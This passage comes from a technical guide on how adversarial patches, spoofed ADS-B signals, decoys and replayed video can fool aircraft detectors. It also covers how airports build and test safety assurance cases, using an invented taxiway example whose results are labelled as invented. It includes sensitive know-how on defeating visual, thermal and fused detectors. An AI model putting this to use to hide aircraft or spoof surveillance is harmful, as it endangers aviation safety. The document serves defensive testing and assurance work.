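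Paper and most ordinary paints have an emissivity of around 0.9 whatever their colour, so a printed pattern nearly vanishes from a thermal image if the whole sheet is at one temperature. In sunlight the dark areas warm up more than the light ones, and a faint copy of the pattern may appear. A tester can check this by viewing a printed panel through a thermal camera at noon and again after dark.

An attacker could target both visible and infrared cameras by choosing materials instead of colours. MEC-Patch arranges materials of different colours and emissivities in a dartboard layout and searches for the arrangement that best fools a detector with visible and infrared inputs. Huang and colleagues argue that the pattern survives a change in temperature because the emission of every material scales equally. That holds for emission alone, but polished aluminium also reflects 85% of the heat radiation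 that reaches it. If the patch is at 300 kelvin and a cold sky radiates like a surface at 250 kelvin, the aluminium emits and reflects a total of 257 watts per square metre and the ceramic 435. Beside a building at 300 kelvin, both totals are 459 and the infrared pattern disappears. Huang and colleagues assume that the object is warmer than its surroundings, and they tested the patch only in simulation.

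Other infrared attacks have worked on real objects. In *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations*, Wei, Yu and Huang (2023) attached pieces of thermal insulation to their targets and fooled pedestrian and vehicle detectors more than 90% of the time. Each patch took half an hour to make. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) reports a 92.59% success rate for cold patches against pedestrian detectors. *AdvDyn* (2026) proposes patches with electrically controlled emissivity, which would let an attacker adapt the pattern to the scene.

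Tests from the air are much rarer. Huang and colleagues mention two methods intended for aerial views, CDU-Patch for drones and PC-PA for high-altitude platforms. The success rates above come from tests on pedestrians and vehicles, so they do not measure how well insulation would hide an aircraft seen from above.

Even without an attack, the thermal contrast between a parked aircraft and the concrete can fade around dawn and dusk, when the two can reach about the same temperature. Thermal satellite images are also coarse. At a GSD of 3.5 metres, a Boeing 737's wingspan covers only about 10 pixels.

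### Transponders and airport surveillance

Many aircraft broadcast their identity and GPS position up to twice a second through a system called ADS-B. If the camera's detector reports a parked aircraft that isn't transmitting, there is usually no problem, because crews switch the transponder off at the stand. If an aircraft is transmitting from the runway and the detector doesn't report it, either the detector has missed it or the broadcast is wrong, and a runway monitor should raise an alarm.

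A missing ADS-B signal does not prove that a runway is empty, because many light and older aircraft have no ADS-B, military aircraft often switch it off, and equipment fails. The Coast Guard aircraft in the 2024 Haneda collision had a transponder but was not broadcasting its position by ADS-B. A camera is most useful for detecting aircraft like this one, but ADS-B cannot confirm those detections.

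ADS-B messages carry no proof of who sent them, so anyone with a suitable radio can report an aircraft that doesn't exist. A real aircraft can also broadcast a false position if someone interferes with its GPS. Airports can check a reported position by multilateration, which compares the times at which a signal reaches several receivers. Suppose a transmitter in a car park broadcasts a position on the runway 1.5 kilometres away, and both places lie on a straight line between two receivers. The false position is 1.5 kilometres closer to one receiver and 1.5 kilometres farther from the other, which changes the difference between the two distances by 3 kilometres. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so the measured difference in arrival times will be about 10 microseconds from the expected one, which multilateration systems can easily detect.

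Larger airports also have a surface movement radar, which detects even aircraft that transmit nothing. A printed panel affects neither this radar nor multilateration, so the two together are probably the best check on a runway camera. They can also expose a replayed video. If the radar tracks an airliner onto stand 14 while the camera still shows an empty stand, the video is probably old.

Transponders are much less useful for monitoring a foreign air base by satellite, because the aircraft of interest often do not transmit and their owner can broadcast false signals.

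### Disappearances and permanent patterns

Even at a brisk taxiing speed of 10 metres per second, an aircraft leaving a stand needs at least 4 seconds to travel 40 metres. If a detector reports an aircraft in one frame and an empty stand in the next, a second later, the software should keep the stand marked as occupied until it has tracked the aircraft out of the area or a person has checked. This rule defeats an attacker who drives a patterned van up to an aircraft that the detector has already found.

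If an effective pattern already surrounds a stand when an aircraft arrives, the detector may never report the aircraft there, and the check fails because no earlier detection disappears. Tracking can still help if the camera also covers the taxiway, because the aircraft's track will end at the edge of the pattern, where no aircraft could have left the scene. If the camera shows only the stand, there is no track to examine.

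Comparing the image directly with a photograph of the empty stand may still reveal an aircraft that the detector misses, because an airliner changes thousands of pixels. Shadows, rain and parked vehicles will also trigger this comparison, so it can only prompt someone to look. A person must have confirmed that the stand was empty when the reference photograph was taken. Using a neural network for the comparison could reintroduce the vulnerability, because pixel attacks also work on networks that detect changes.

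In satellite imagery, an aircraft's disappearance is weak evidence of an attack, because the aircraft could easily have departed in the 96 minutes between two images. An analyst needs flight data or another pass to tell a departure from an attack. A permanent false aircraft is easier to notice because it stays in exactly the same place for months. But a retired airliner in storage also stays in place, and an opponent can move an inflatable decoy overnight.

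### One fused detector or two separate ones

A fused detector combines data from two sensors to produce a single list of detections. It can find an aircraft from two cues that would each be too weak alone. This helps in fog or at night, but the result may depend too heavily on one sensor.

Suppose a fused detector adds a raw score of 3 from a camera to a raw score of 2 from a radar. The total of 5 gives a confidence of 0.99. If a patch changes the camera's score to −6, the total falls to −4 and the confidence to 0.02, so the fused detector misses the aircraft even though the radar data have not changed. A separate radar detector with the same score of 2 would still report the aircraft with a confidence of 0.88.

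Limiting how far each input can lower the score reduces this weakness. If the camera's contribution could not fall below −1, the total in the example would be 1 and the confidence 0.73. Developers can also train the detector on examples in which one input is missing or wrong. A tester should attack each input alone and then both together, and run the same attacks on two single-sensor detectors for comparison. If attacking the camera alone hides more aircraft from the fused detector than from the two separate detectors combined, fusion has made the system easier to attack.

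Separate detectors also let an operator see when the sensors disagree. A fused detector outputs a single number, which does not show whether they agreed. The safest arrangement is to use the fused detector for routine detection and run at least one single-sensor detector beside it, if possible with a different network and different training data. Two detectors trained on labels from the same faulty source may make the same mistakes.

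The table gives the effects to expect from physics and from the way each system works. They are starting points for tests, not results.

| Act | Visible camera | Radar | Thermal camera | ADS-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed panel beside an aircraft | May miss the aircraft | Little effect | Little effect at an even temperature | No effect |
| Ordinary cloth over an aircraft | Aircraft hidden | Most echoes remain | Aircraft partly or fully hidden | No effect |
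| Radar-treated inflatable aircraft | False aircraft | Possible false aircraft | May look wrong for an aircraft that has just landed | Silent, like most parked aircraft |
| Corner reflectors | Small objects, often unnoticed | Wrong type or a false aircraft | Little effect | No effect |
| GPS interference | Wrong map position if the camera is on a drone | Little effect on a fixed radar | Same as the visible camera | Missing or wrong position |
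| Replayed video | Old scene | No effect | No effect if it uses a separate link | No effect |

### What to do when the sources disagree

When sources disagree, the operator should act on the answer that would do less harm if it were wrong, until a person or another independent source resolves the disagreement. A runway or stand counts as occupied if any working source reports an aircraft there. In a search, the area stays on the list of places to check. For a satellite count, the analyst reports both numbers and why they differ, because averaging counts of seven and eleven aircraft, for example, would give a number that matches neither source.

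Before suspecting an attack, the operator should check that both sources cover the same place at the same time. An optical image from 10:00 and a SAR image from 13:00 may differ only because an aircraft left at noon.

This rule can give staff too many disagreements to resolve. With the miss rates from the first example, the camera and radar disagree about 0.05 × 0.96 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 8.6% of the aircraft that are present. An airport that checks 400 occupied stands a day would have about 34 disagreements to resolve, and staff would soon stop taking them seriously. For a stand that nobody is about to use, the software can wait several seconds to see whether the disagreement persists before calling anyone, but it should not release the stand while it waits.

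An attacker can also exploit the rule by creating false aircraft to keep stands closed. On an apron, a delay is usually better than a collision, but the operator should limit the delay by setting a deadline for someone to check the stand in person. The operator should also log the time, place and cause of every disagreement. Random errors will be scattered around the airport, while repeated camera misses on one stand, always with the same van nearby, would justify inspecting the van.

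## Arguing that the detector is safe enough and keeping it so

After an airport has tested its detector with attacks and added defences, it still has to decide whether to rely on the detector. An assurance case sets out the argument for that decision, including a safety claim, the conditions in which it should hold, the evidence, and the remaining doubts. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) divides this work for a machine-learning component into six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Developers usually go through the stages more than once.

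### Do published cases include an attacker?

Published safety cases for machine-learned detectors mostly don't consider deliberate attacks. The most complete example comes from overhead imagery, though not from aviation. In *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection*, Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues (2023) required their detector to work across land types, fire sizes, cloud cover and seasons, but did not consider anyone trying to hide or fake a fire.

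The independent tests in their case are still worth copying. The developers found no false alarms in 1,000 image tiles. People from another organisation then chose new images, and every urban one produced many false detections, so Hawkins and colleagues excluded urban areas from the claim. In a later test they judged the results by eye and counted 0, 27 or 96 false alarms, depending on how strictly they treated doubtful pixels. The limit was 52 a month, so the test plan needs to specify how to treat doubtful pixels.

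*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) considers a system that uses a camera on a taxiing aircraft to detect No Entry signs and warn the crew. The system must miss a sign in no more than 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. It examines 12 images in a row and confirms a sign if its neural network detects one in at least six. If the network has a 10% chance of missing the sign in each image, independently of the other images, the chance that it misses the sign in seven or more of the 12 is about 0.00005, a quarter of the limit.

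The calculation assumes that nobody has tampered with the images, and Pai leaves robustness for later work. If a patch hid the sign in all 12 images, such attacks would have to happen in fewer than about 1 in 6,700 taxi operations for the system to meet its limit. Pai suggests reserving part of the network's error allowance for abnormal inputs, perhaps measured by how often they cause failures. That could work for fog, but it may not work for attacks, because the attacker decides how often they happen.

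Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, tested a certification process on a YOLOv8 detector for surveillance aircraft. Their robustness tests cover blur, noise and partly hidden objects but explicitly exclude adversarial scenarios. The process combines scores for development, verification, quality assurance and configuration management into an overall score out of 100. With equal weights, scores of 95, 95, 95 and 45 average 82.5, which the scheme calls "strong assurance" even if the 45 is for verification, so a reviewer should ask for the lowest score as well as the overall one.

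Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) come closer in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*. They flew eighteen approaches with a camera-based landing system and measured the network's sensitivity by altering runway images with blurred squares and targeted patches. A sensitivity map can show where a patch would do the most harm, but producing one doesn't involve searching for the most harmful patch.

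Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that conventional assurance has worked for machine learning up to level C in a few applications, including runway sign classification. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) develops a safety argument for a hypothetical level A system. The argument rests on three properties, including innocuity, which means that anything the system does beyond its requirements causes no unacceptable harm. A detector's reaction to a printed pattern is a good example of behaviour beyond its requirements, so evidence about adversarial attacks fits naturally under innocuity.

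### The claim for taxiway K

In the invented example, an airport has closed part of taxiway K for repairs. A camera on a tethered drone, 120 metres up, watches the 200 metres between the entrance and the workers. Each pixel covers about 0.05 metres of ground. The detector examines two frames a second and warns the controller if it finds an aircraft in any three of the first eight frames. An aircraft taxiing at 10 metres per second needs 20 seconds to reach the workers, so a warning within 4 seconds leaves at least 16 seconds for the controller to call the pilot and the pilot to stop.

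Two simple devices supplement the camera. A light beam crosses the entrance 3.5 metres above the ground, where an airliner's fuselage will break it but works vehicles pass underneath. A lamp in the camera's view blinks in a random sequence that the server chooses, so an old recording will show the wrong sequence.

| Part of the case | Entry |
|---|---|
| Main claim | If an airliner enters the closed section, the controller gets a warning within 4 seconds, even if a pattern in the scene defeats the detector |
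| Weaker claim | If a small aircraft enters, the controller gets the same warning at least 90% of the time, provided nobody is attacking the detector |
| Operational design domain | Daylight, visibility of at least 5 km, wind below 12 metres per second, no snow, taxiing speed up to 10 metres per second |
| Outside that domain | The display reads "not available" and the airport posts a person at the entrance |
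| Threat model | Somebody with an airfield pass and full knowledge of the detector lays printed sheets up to 3 metres wide; an intruder replays old video |
| Not covered | Someone who defeats the camera and the beam on the same day; live editing of the video |

The sheets are a more realistic threat here than on a busy apron. A works site is full of tarpaulins, so one more would attract little attention, and a 3-metre sheet is nearly 60 pixels wide in the image.

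The claim for small aircraft is weaker because a Cessna 172 is only 2.7 metres tall and passes under the beam.

### What 299 entries without a miss can support

Before the closure, the team recorded ordinary traffic on the taxiway and ran the service on 299 entries, each by a different aircraft. The service missed none. The upper bound used for the die-cast vehicles applies here too. If the true miss rate were 1% and entries were independent, the chance of no misses would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or 4.95%, so the test supports a miss rate below 1% at 95% confidence. With 298 entries the chance would be just over 5%, so 299 is the minimum. A team would need 473 entries to support the same claim with one miss.

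The team has to fix the number in advance. If it repeats the test with new entries after each failure, a service with a true miss rate of 1% has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

Each entry counts as one trial, however many frames it contains. Two and a half minutes of video of one parked aircraft contain about 300 frames but are a single trial, and one trial without a miss supports only the claim that the miss rate is below 95%.

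Intermediate cases are harder. Suppose a test has 30 aircraft with 10 frames each, and ρ is the correlation between results for frames of the same aircraft. The 300 frames are then worth roughly

300 / (1 + 9ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, that is about 55, and the bound is 5.3%. But a test with no misses provides no data for estimating ρ, so the cautious choice is to count the 30 aircraft, which gives 9.5%. Balduzzi and colleagues measured how long their landing system's errors stayed correlated, and a developer needs a measurement like that before treating widely spaced frames as separate trials.

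Each subgroup needs its own bound. Only 40 of the 299 entries were by small aircraft, so for them the data support a miss rate below 7.2%, not below 1%. That is enough for the weaker claim, but only by a small margin.

Pai's example requires 26,393 independent samples, far more than 299, because it serves a different purpose. Pai wants to estimate a miss rate near 10% to within 1.2 percentage points, with at most a 0.1% chance of a larger error, and uses a formula that assumes very little about the data. Pai also points out that successive real frames are correlated, so the final verification has to use realistic sequences even though the formula behind the requirement assumes independent images.

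### The worst case beside the average

A detector can have a miss rate below 1% and still always fail in one narrow set of conditions, such as when a white aircraft appears in the first minutes after sunrise, if less than 1% of traffic meets those conditions. An attacker can wait for these conditions or create them, so the average miss rate over ordinary traffic does not bound the risk from an attack.

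In the example, the team computed a pattern for a 3-metre sheet and pasted it into recordings at six positions on the taxiway, with 40 different aircraft at each.

| Test | Missed warnings | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 0 of 299 | Below 1% |
| Pattern, average over six positions | 18 of 240 | 7.5% |
| Pattern, worst position | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Shuffled control, worst position | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |
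| Pattern, worst position, 40 new aircraft | 10 of 40 | 25%, with an upper bound of 39% |

The final row is the most important. The 30% probably overstates how bad that position is, because the highest of six results tends to be partly bad luck. Repeating the test there with new aircraft removes this bias. The 39% is the 95% upper bound for that pattern in that position and does not apply to untried patterns.

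An assurance case should give both the average and the worst case, and describe the worst case in enough detail for others to reproduce it. If it gave only the 7.5% average, an attacker who tried all six positions would find a worse case that the airport had not been told about.

### When to stop looking for attacks

Unless a certified defence applies, searching for attacks can't prove that no worse attack exists. The team still has to stop searching eventually, and without a written rule for when to stop, it will be tempted to do so when the results look good.

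The team can stop searching and reject the claim after one confirmed attack above the agreed limit. To accept the claim, it has to complete the whole plan, which covers each type of attack in the threat model, including adaptive ones. It should also test the search on a copy of the detector with a planted weakness, such as a copy trained to ignore aircraft near a red square. If the search misses that weakness, its failure to find others is little evidence that there are none.

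Within each type of attack, the team can start from many random patterns. After 99 starts, a hundredth would have a 1% chance of producing the strongest attack so far, because each of the 100 is equally likely to be the strongest. This helps the team judge whether more random starts are worthwhile, but it does not show how much stronger the next attack might be or what another method would find.

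A workable rule is to compare the worst miss rate from all 99 starts with the worst from the first 66. If the last 33 starts raised it by more than two percentage points, the team runs another 99. It should ignore smaller increases, since the strongest attack will fall in the last third of the starts one time in three by chance. If the team changes a defence, it restarts the whole search.

### A robust detector or a safe system

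The airport could claim either that the detector resists attack or that people on taxiway K stay safe when an attack succeeds. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue strongly for the second claim. Because nobody knows exactly how a neural network works, they would treat it as an untrusted black box and have other components check it while it runs. They think it is intrinsically difficult to make the network itself trustworthy, and they doubt that attempts to do so provide much credible assurance.

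A printed sheet can't affect the beam, an engineer can understand it completely, and it works the same way after the supplier replaces the network. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends keeping machine learning out of such guards where possible, because a guard needs more assurance than the sensor it protects and learned behaviour may be impossible to verify.

A claim about the detector itself also has good arguments behind it. A simple guard is often inadequate, as the example of the small aircraft passing under the beam shows. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a guard for a perception system may itself need AI, and see merit in both approaches. A developer can also reuse evidence about a detector at other airports with similar cameras, while an argument that depends on a beam has to be rebuilt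 for each site. If the detector is easy to fool, the airport is often relying on the beam alone.

For airliners on taxiway K, the system claim is the better choice. If the worst tested pattern hides 39% of them from the detector and the beam fails less than 1% of the time, the detector and beam will both miss fewer than 0.4% of them, assuming the two fail independently. The true figure may be higher, because experiments with conventional software found that using different designs usually helps much less than it would if their failures were independent, according to *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020).

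When the detector is under attack, the safety case supports no claim about how well it detects small aircraft. The airport can keep these aircraft off the neighbouring taxiways during the works, post a person at the entrance, or openly accept the risk.

### What each test supports

The results below are invented, like the rest of the case.

| Test and result | What it supports | What it cannot support |
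|---|---|---|
| 299 recorded entries, none missed | A miss rate below 1% for similar traffic and light | Resistance to attack; reliability in winter or with diggers and dust on the taxiway |
| White-box pixel attack hides every aircraft with changes of 4 grey levels | The video link needs protection | Any estimate of how likely a break-in is |
| Simulated sheet, worst position, 10 of 40 missed | The detector alone can't support the main claim | The effect of a printed sheet |
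| Printed sheet, same position, 2 of 20 missed | The pattern can survive printing and the camera | That printing weakens it, since the true rate could be 28% |
| 299 airliners cross the beam, all trigger it | A beam failure rate below 1% | Small aircraft; a cause that disables the camera and the beam together |
| 20 replayed recordings, all caught by the lamp check | Old video will probably not go unnoticed | Detection of live editing that leaves the lamp alone |

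The diggers and dust are probably the largest ordinary source of doubt. The team recorded its traffic before the works began, so none of its test images show the scene the service will monitor. A week's trial with a person at the entrance would at least measure the false alarms, and a few towed aircraft would provide some evidence about missed aircraft.

### Monitoring and its false alarms

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) argues that testing on held-out images can't be enough for an assurance case. Monitoring the detector in service adds protection, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) demonstrates such monitoring on runway detection. A monitor can compare each image with the training images, track the detector's confidence, or examine signals inside the network. The internal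 signals matter because the network can lack the features it needs even when the image looks normal and the detector's confidence is high.

Monitors must detect both gradual drift and single odd images, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that different alerts may need different responses. On taxiway K, a wrong lamp sequence should take the service out of use immediately, while a slow loss of sharpness over two weeks probably means the lens needs cleaning.

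Confidence monitoring can't catch a hidden aircraft, because it has no box in the final list and so no confidence to check. The service can also save weaker candidates, such as those with scores between 0.2 and 0.5. That would have caught the successful decals that Shrestha and colleagues showed, which left scores just under the threshold, but not the jets in the example from Adhikari and colleagues, whose scores were mostly close to zero.

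False alarms are the practical limit on monitoring. At two frames a second, a 12-hour day produces 86,400 frames. In tests on three collections of ordinary photographs, a monitor described by Savva and colleagues let through at most 5% of adversarial images but also rejected about 13% of normal ones. At that rate, it would reject more than 11,000 normal frames a day on taxiway K. Even a monitor that flagged only 0.1% of frames would produce 86 flags a day. If these came in runs of 20 frames, for instance as a cloud's shadow crossed the taxiway, staff would have about four episodes a day to look at, or roughly 1,500 a year, and perhaps none would be an attack.

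The airport should therefore decide how many alerts a day its staff can investigate and use that number to set the monitor's limit. It then has to measure how many attacks the monitor still catches at that limit.

### Reviewers who never see a real warning

Aircraft almost never enter a closed taxiway. If one does so once in five years and the service gives one false warning a day, only one warning in about 1,800 will be real. Hawkins and colleagues recognised a similar danger in wildfire detection, where false alerts might lead operators to ignore genuine ones or switch the system off.

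Months without an incident are also almost no evidence about misses, because there has been no aircraft to miss. The airport can test for misses by towing an aircraft into the closed section once a month, with the workers withdrawn and without telling the controller on duty when. Each drill tests the camera, the display and the controller together. Twelve successful drills support only the claim that the failure rate is below 22%, but drills can still reveal a muted loudspeaker or a controller who has stopped looking.

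The opposite problem is that people rely on the detector too much. Once the service has run for a while, a works supervisor may stop watching the entrance, and the airport loses a protection that its safety assessment probably assumed. The case should name every task that people must keep doing and check that they still do it. Controllers also need to see what triggered a warning. In the trial by Sridhar and colleagues, people gave the detector low usability scores because they found its decisions hard to interpret in complex, fast-changing scenes.

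After any missed aircraft or unexplained false detection, the operator should save the original video, the software version, the threshold and the monitor readings before anyone restarts the system. Running the saved frames through the same version shows whether the error repeats. If it does, an analyst can cover parts of the scene one at a time to find the cause. Nobody should close the report as a "random error" before these checks are done. A confirmed pattern goes to the supplier and, where the rules require it, to the authority, and it becomes a permanent test for later versions.

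### Model files, image supply and retesting

An attacker who can replace the model file doesn't need an adversarial patch to fool the detector. The supplier should therefore sign each file, and the service should refuse to load one without a valid signature. The operator also needs a record of who approved each version and a tested way to return to the previous one. Each image frame should carry an authenticated timestamp and sequence number so that missing or repeated frames can be detected.

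The evidence applies to the version of the detector that was tested, used with the same camera. Sridhar and colleagues found that their experimental detector was exposed to unfamiliar vehicles and conditions after certification, and that there was no structured process for updating it later. The table lists suggested tests to repeat.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained network | Entries the developers have not seen, and all attacks recomputed for the new version |
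| Compression, or a new processor | White-box attacks on the version as installed, and its speed after an hour of running |
| New camera, lens or height | Simulated sheets at their new size in pixels, then a short outdoor trial |
| New confidence threshold | Misses, false alarms and the worst case, from saved scores where possible |
| New image supplier or processing | Noise and scale tests, then attacks computed through the new processing |
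| New markings or works | False alarms during a week with a person at the entrance |

Savva and colleagues note that adversarial training loses much of its effect when developers compress a network by converting its parameters from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers, a common step for small onboard computers. This loss is easy to overlook because accuracy on ordinary images may hardly change. A supplier that tested the full-size network therefore has to test the compressed one too.

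Old attack files are a poor test of a new version, just as old patches are a poor test of a defence. Test images also become less useful with reuse. If developers choose among ten versions by their results on the same 299 entries, an error-free result for the chosen version no longer supports the 1% claim.

### A reviewer's checklist

Any of these signs is a reason to ask for more evidence:

- The claim is that the detector is "robust", with no list of attacks, sizes or conditions.
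- The test called adversarial uses random noise. Savva and colleagues, for example, used Gaussian noise as the attack when they tested infrared as a fallback for a camera, which measures resistance to a degraded sensor.
- The report counts frames and never says how many different aircraft they show.
- There is an average miss rate but no worst case, or the worst case comes from the same images that the team used to find it.
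- Nobody tested a control patch.
- The attacks predate the defence, or the team computed them on the undefended detector.
- The attack never succeeds, even with changes large enough to erase the aircraft.
- The team decided when to stop searching after it saw the results.
- Results for cars, models or simulated scenes appear as results for full-size aircraft.
- The only measure is AP, with no misses or false alarms at the threshold in use.
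- The developers chose all the test images themselves.
- A fallback sensor appears in the argument, but nobody has looked for causes that would disable it together with the camera.
- "A person checks the output", but that person sees only images with the detector's boxes already drawn.
- The tested file and the installed file have different checksums.
- The case lists no remaining doubts.
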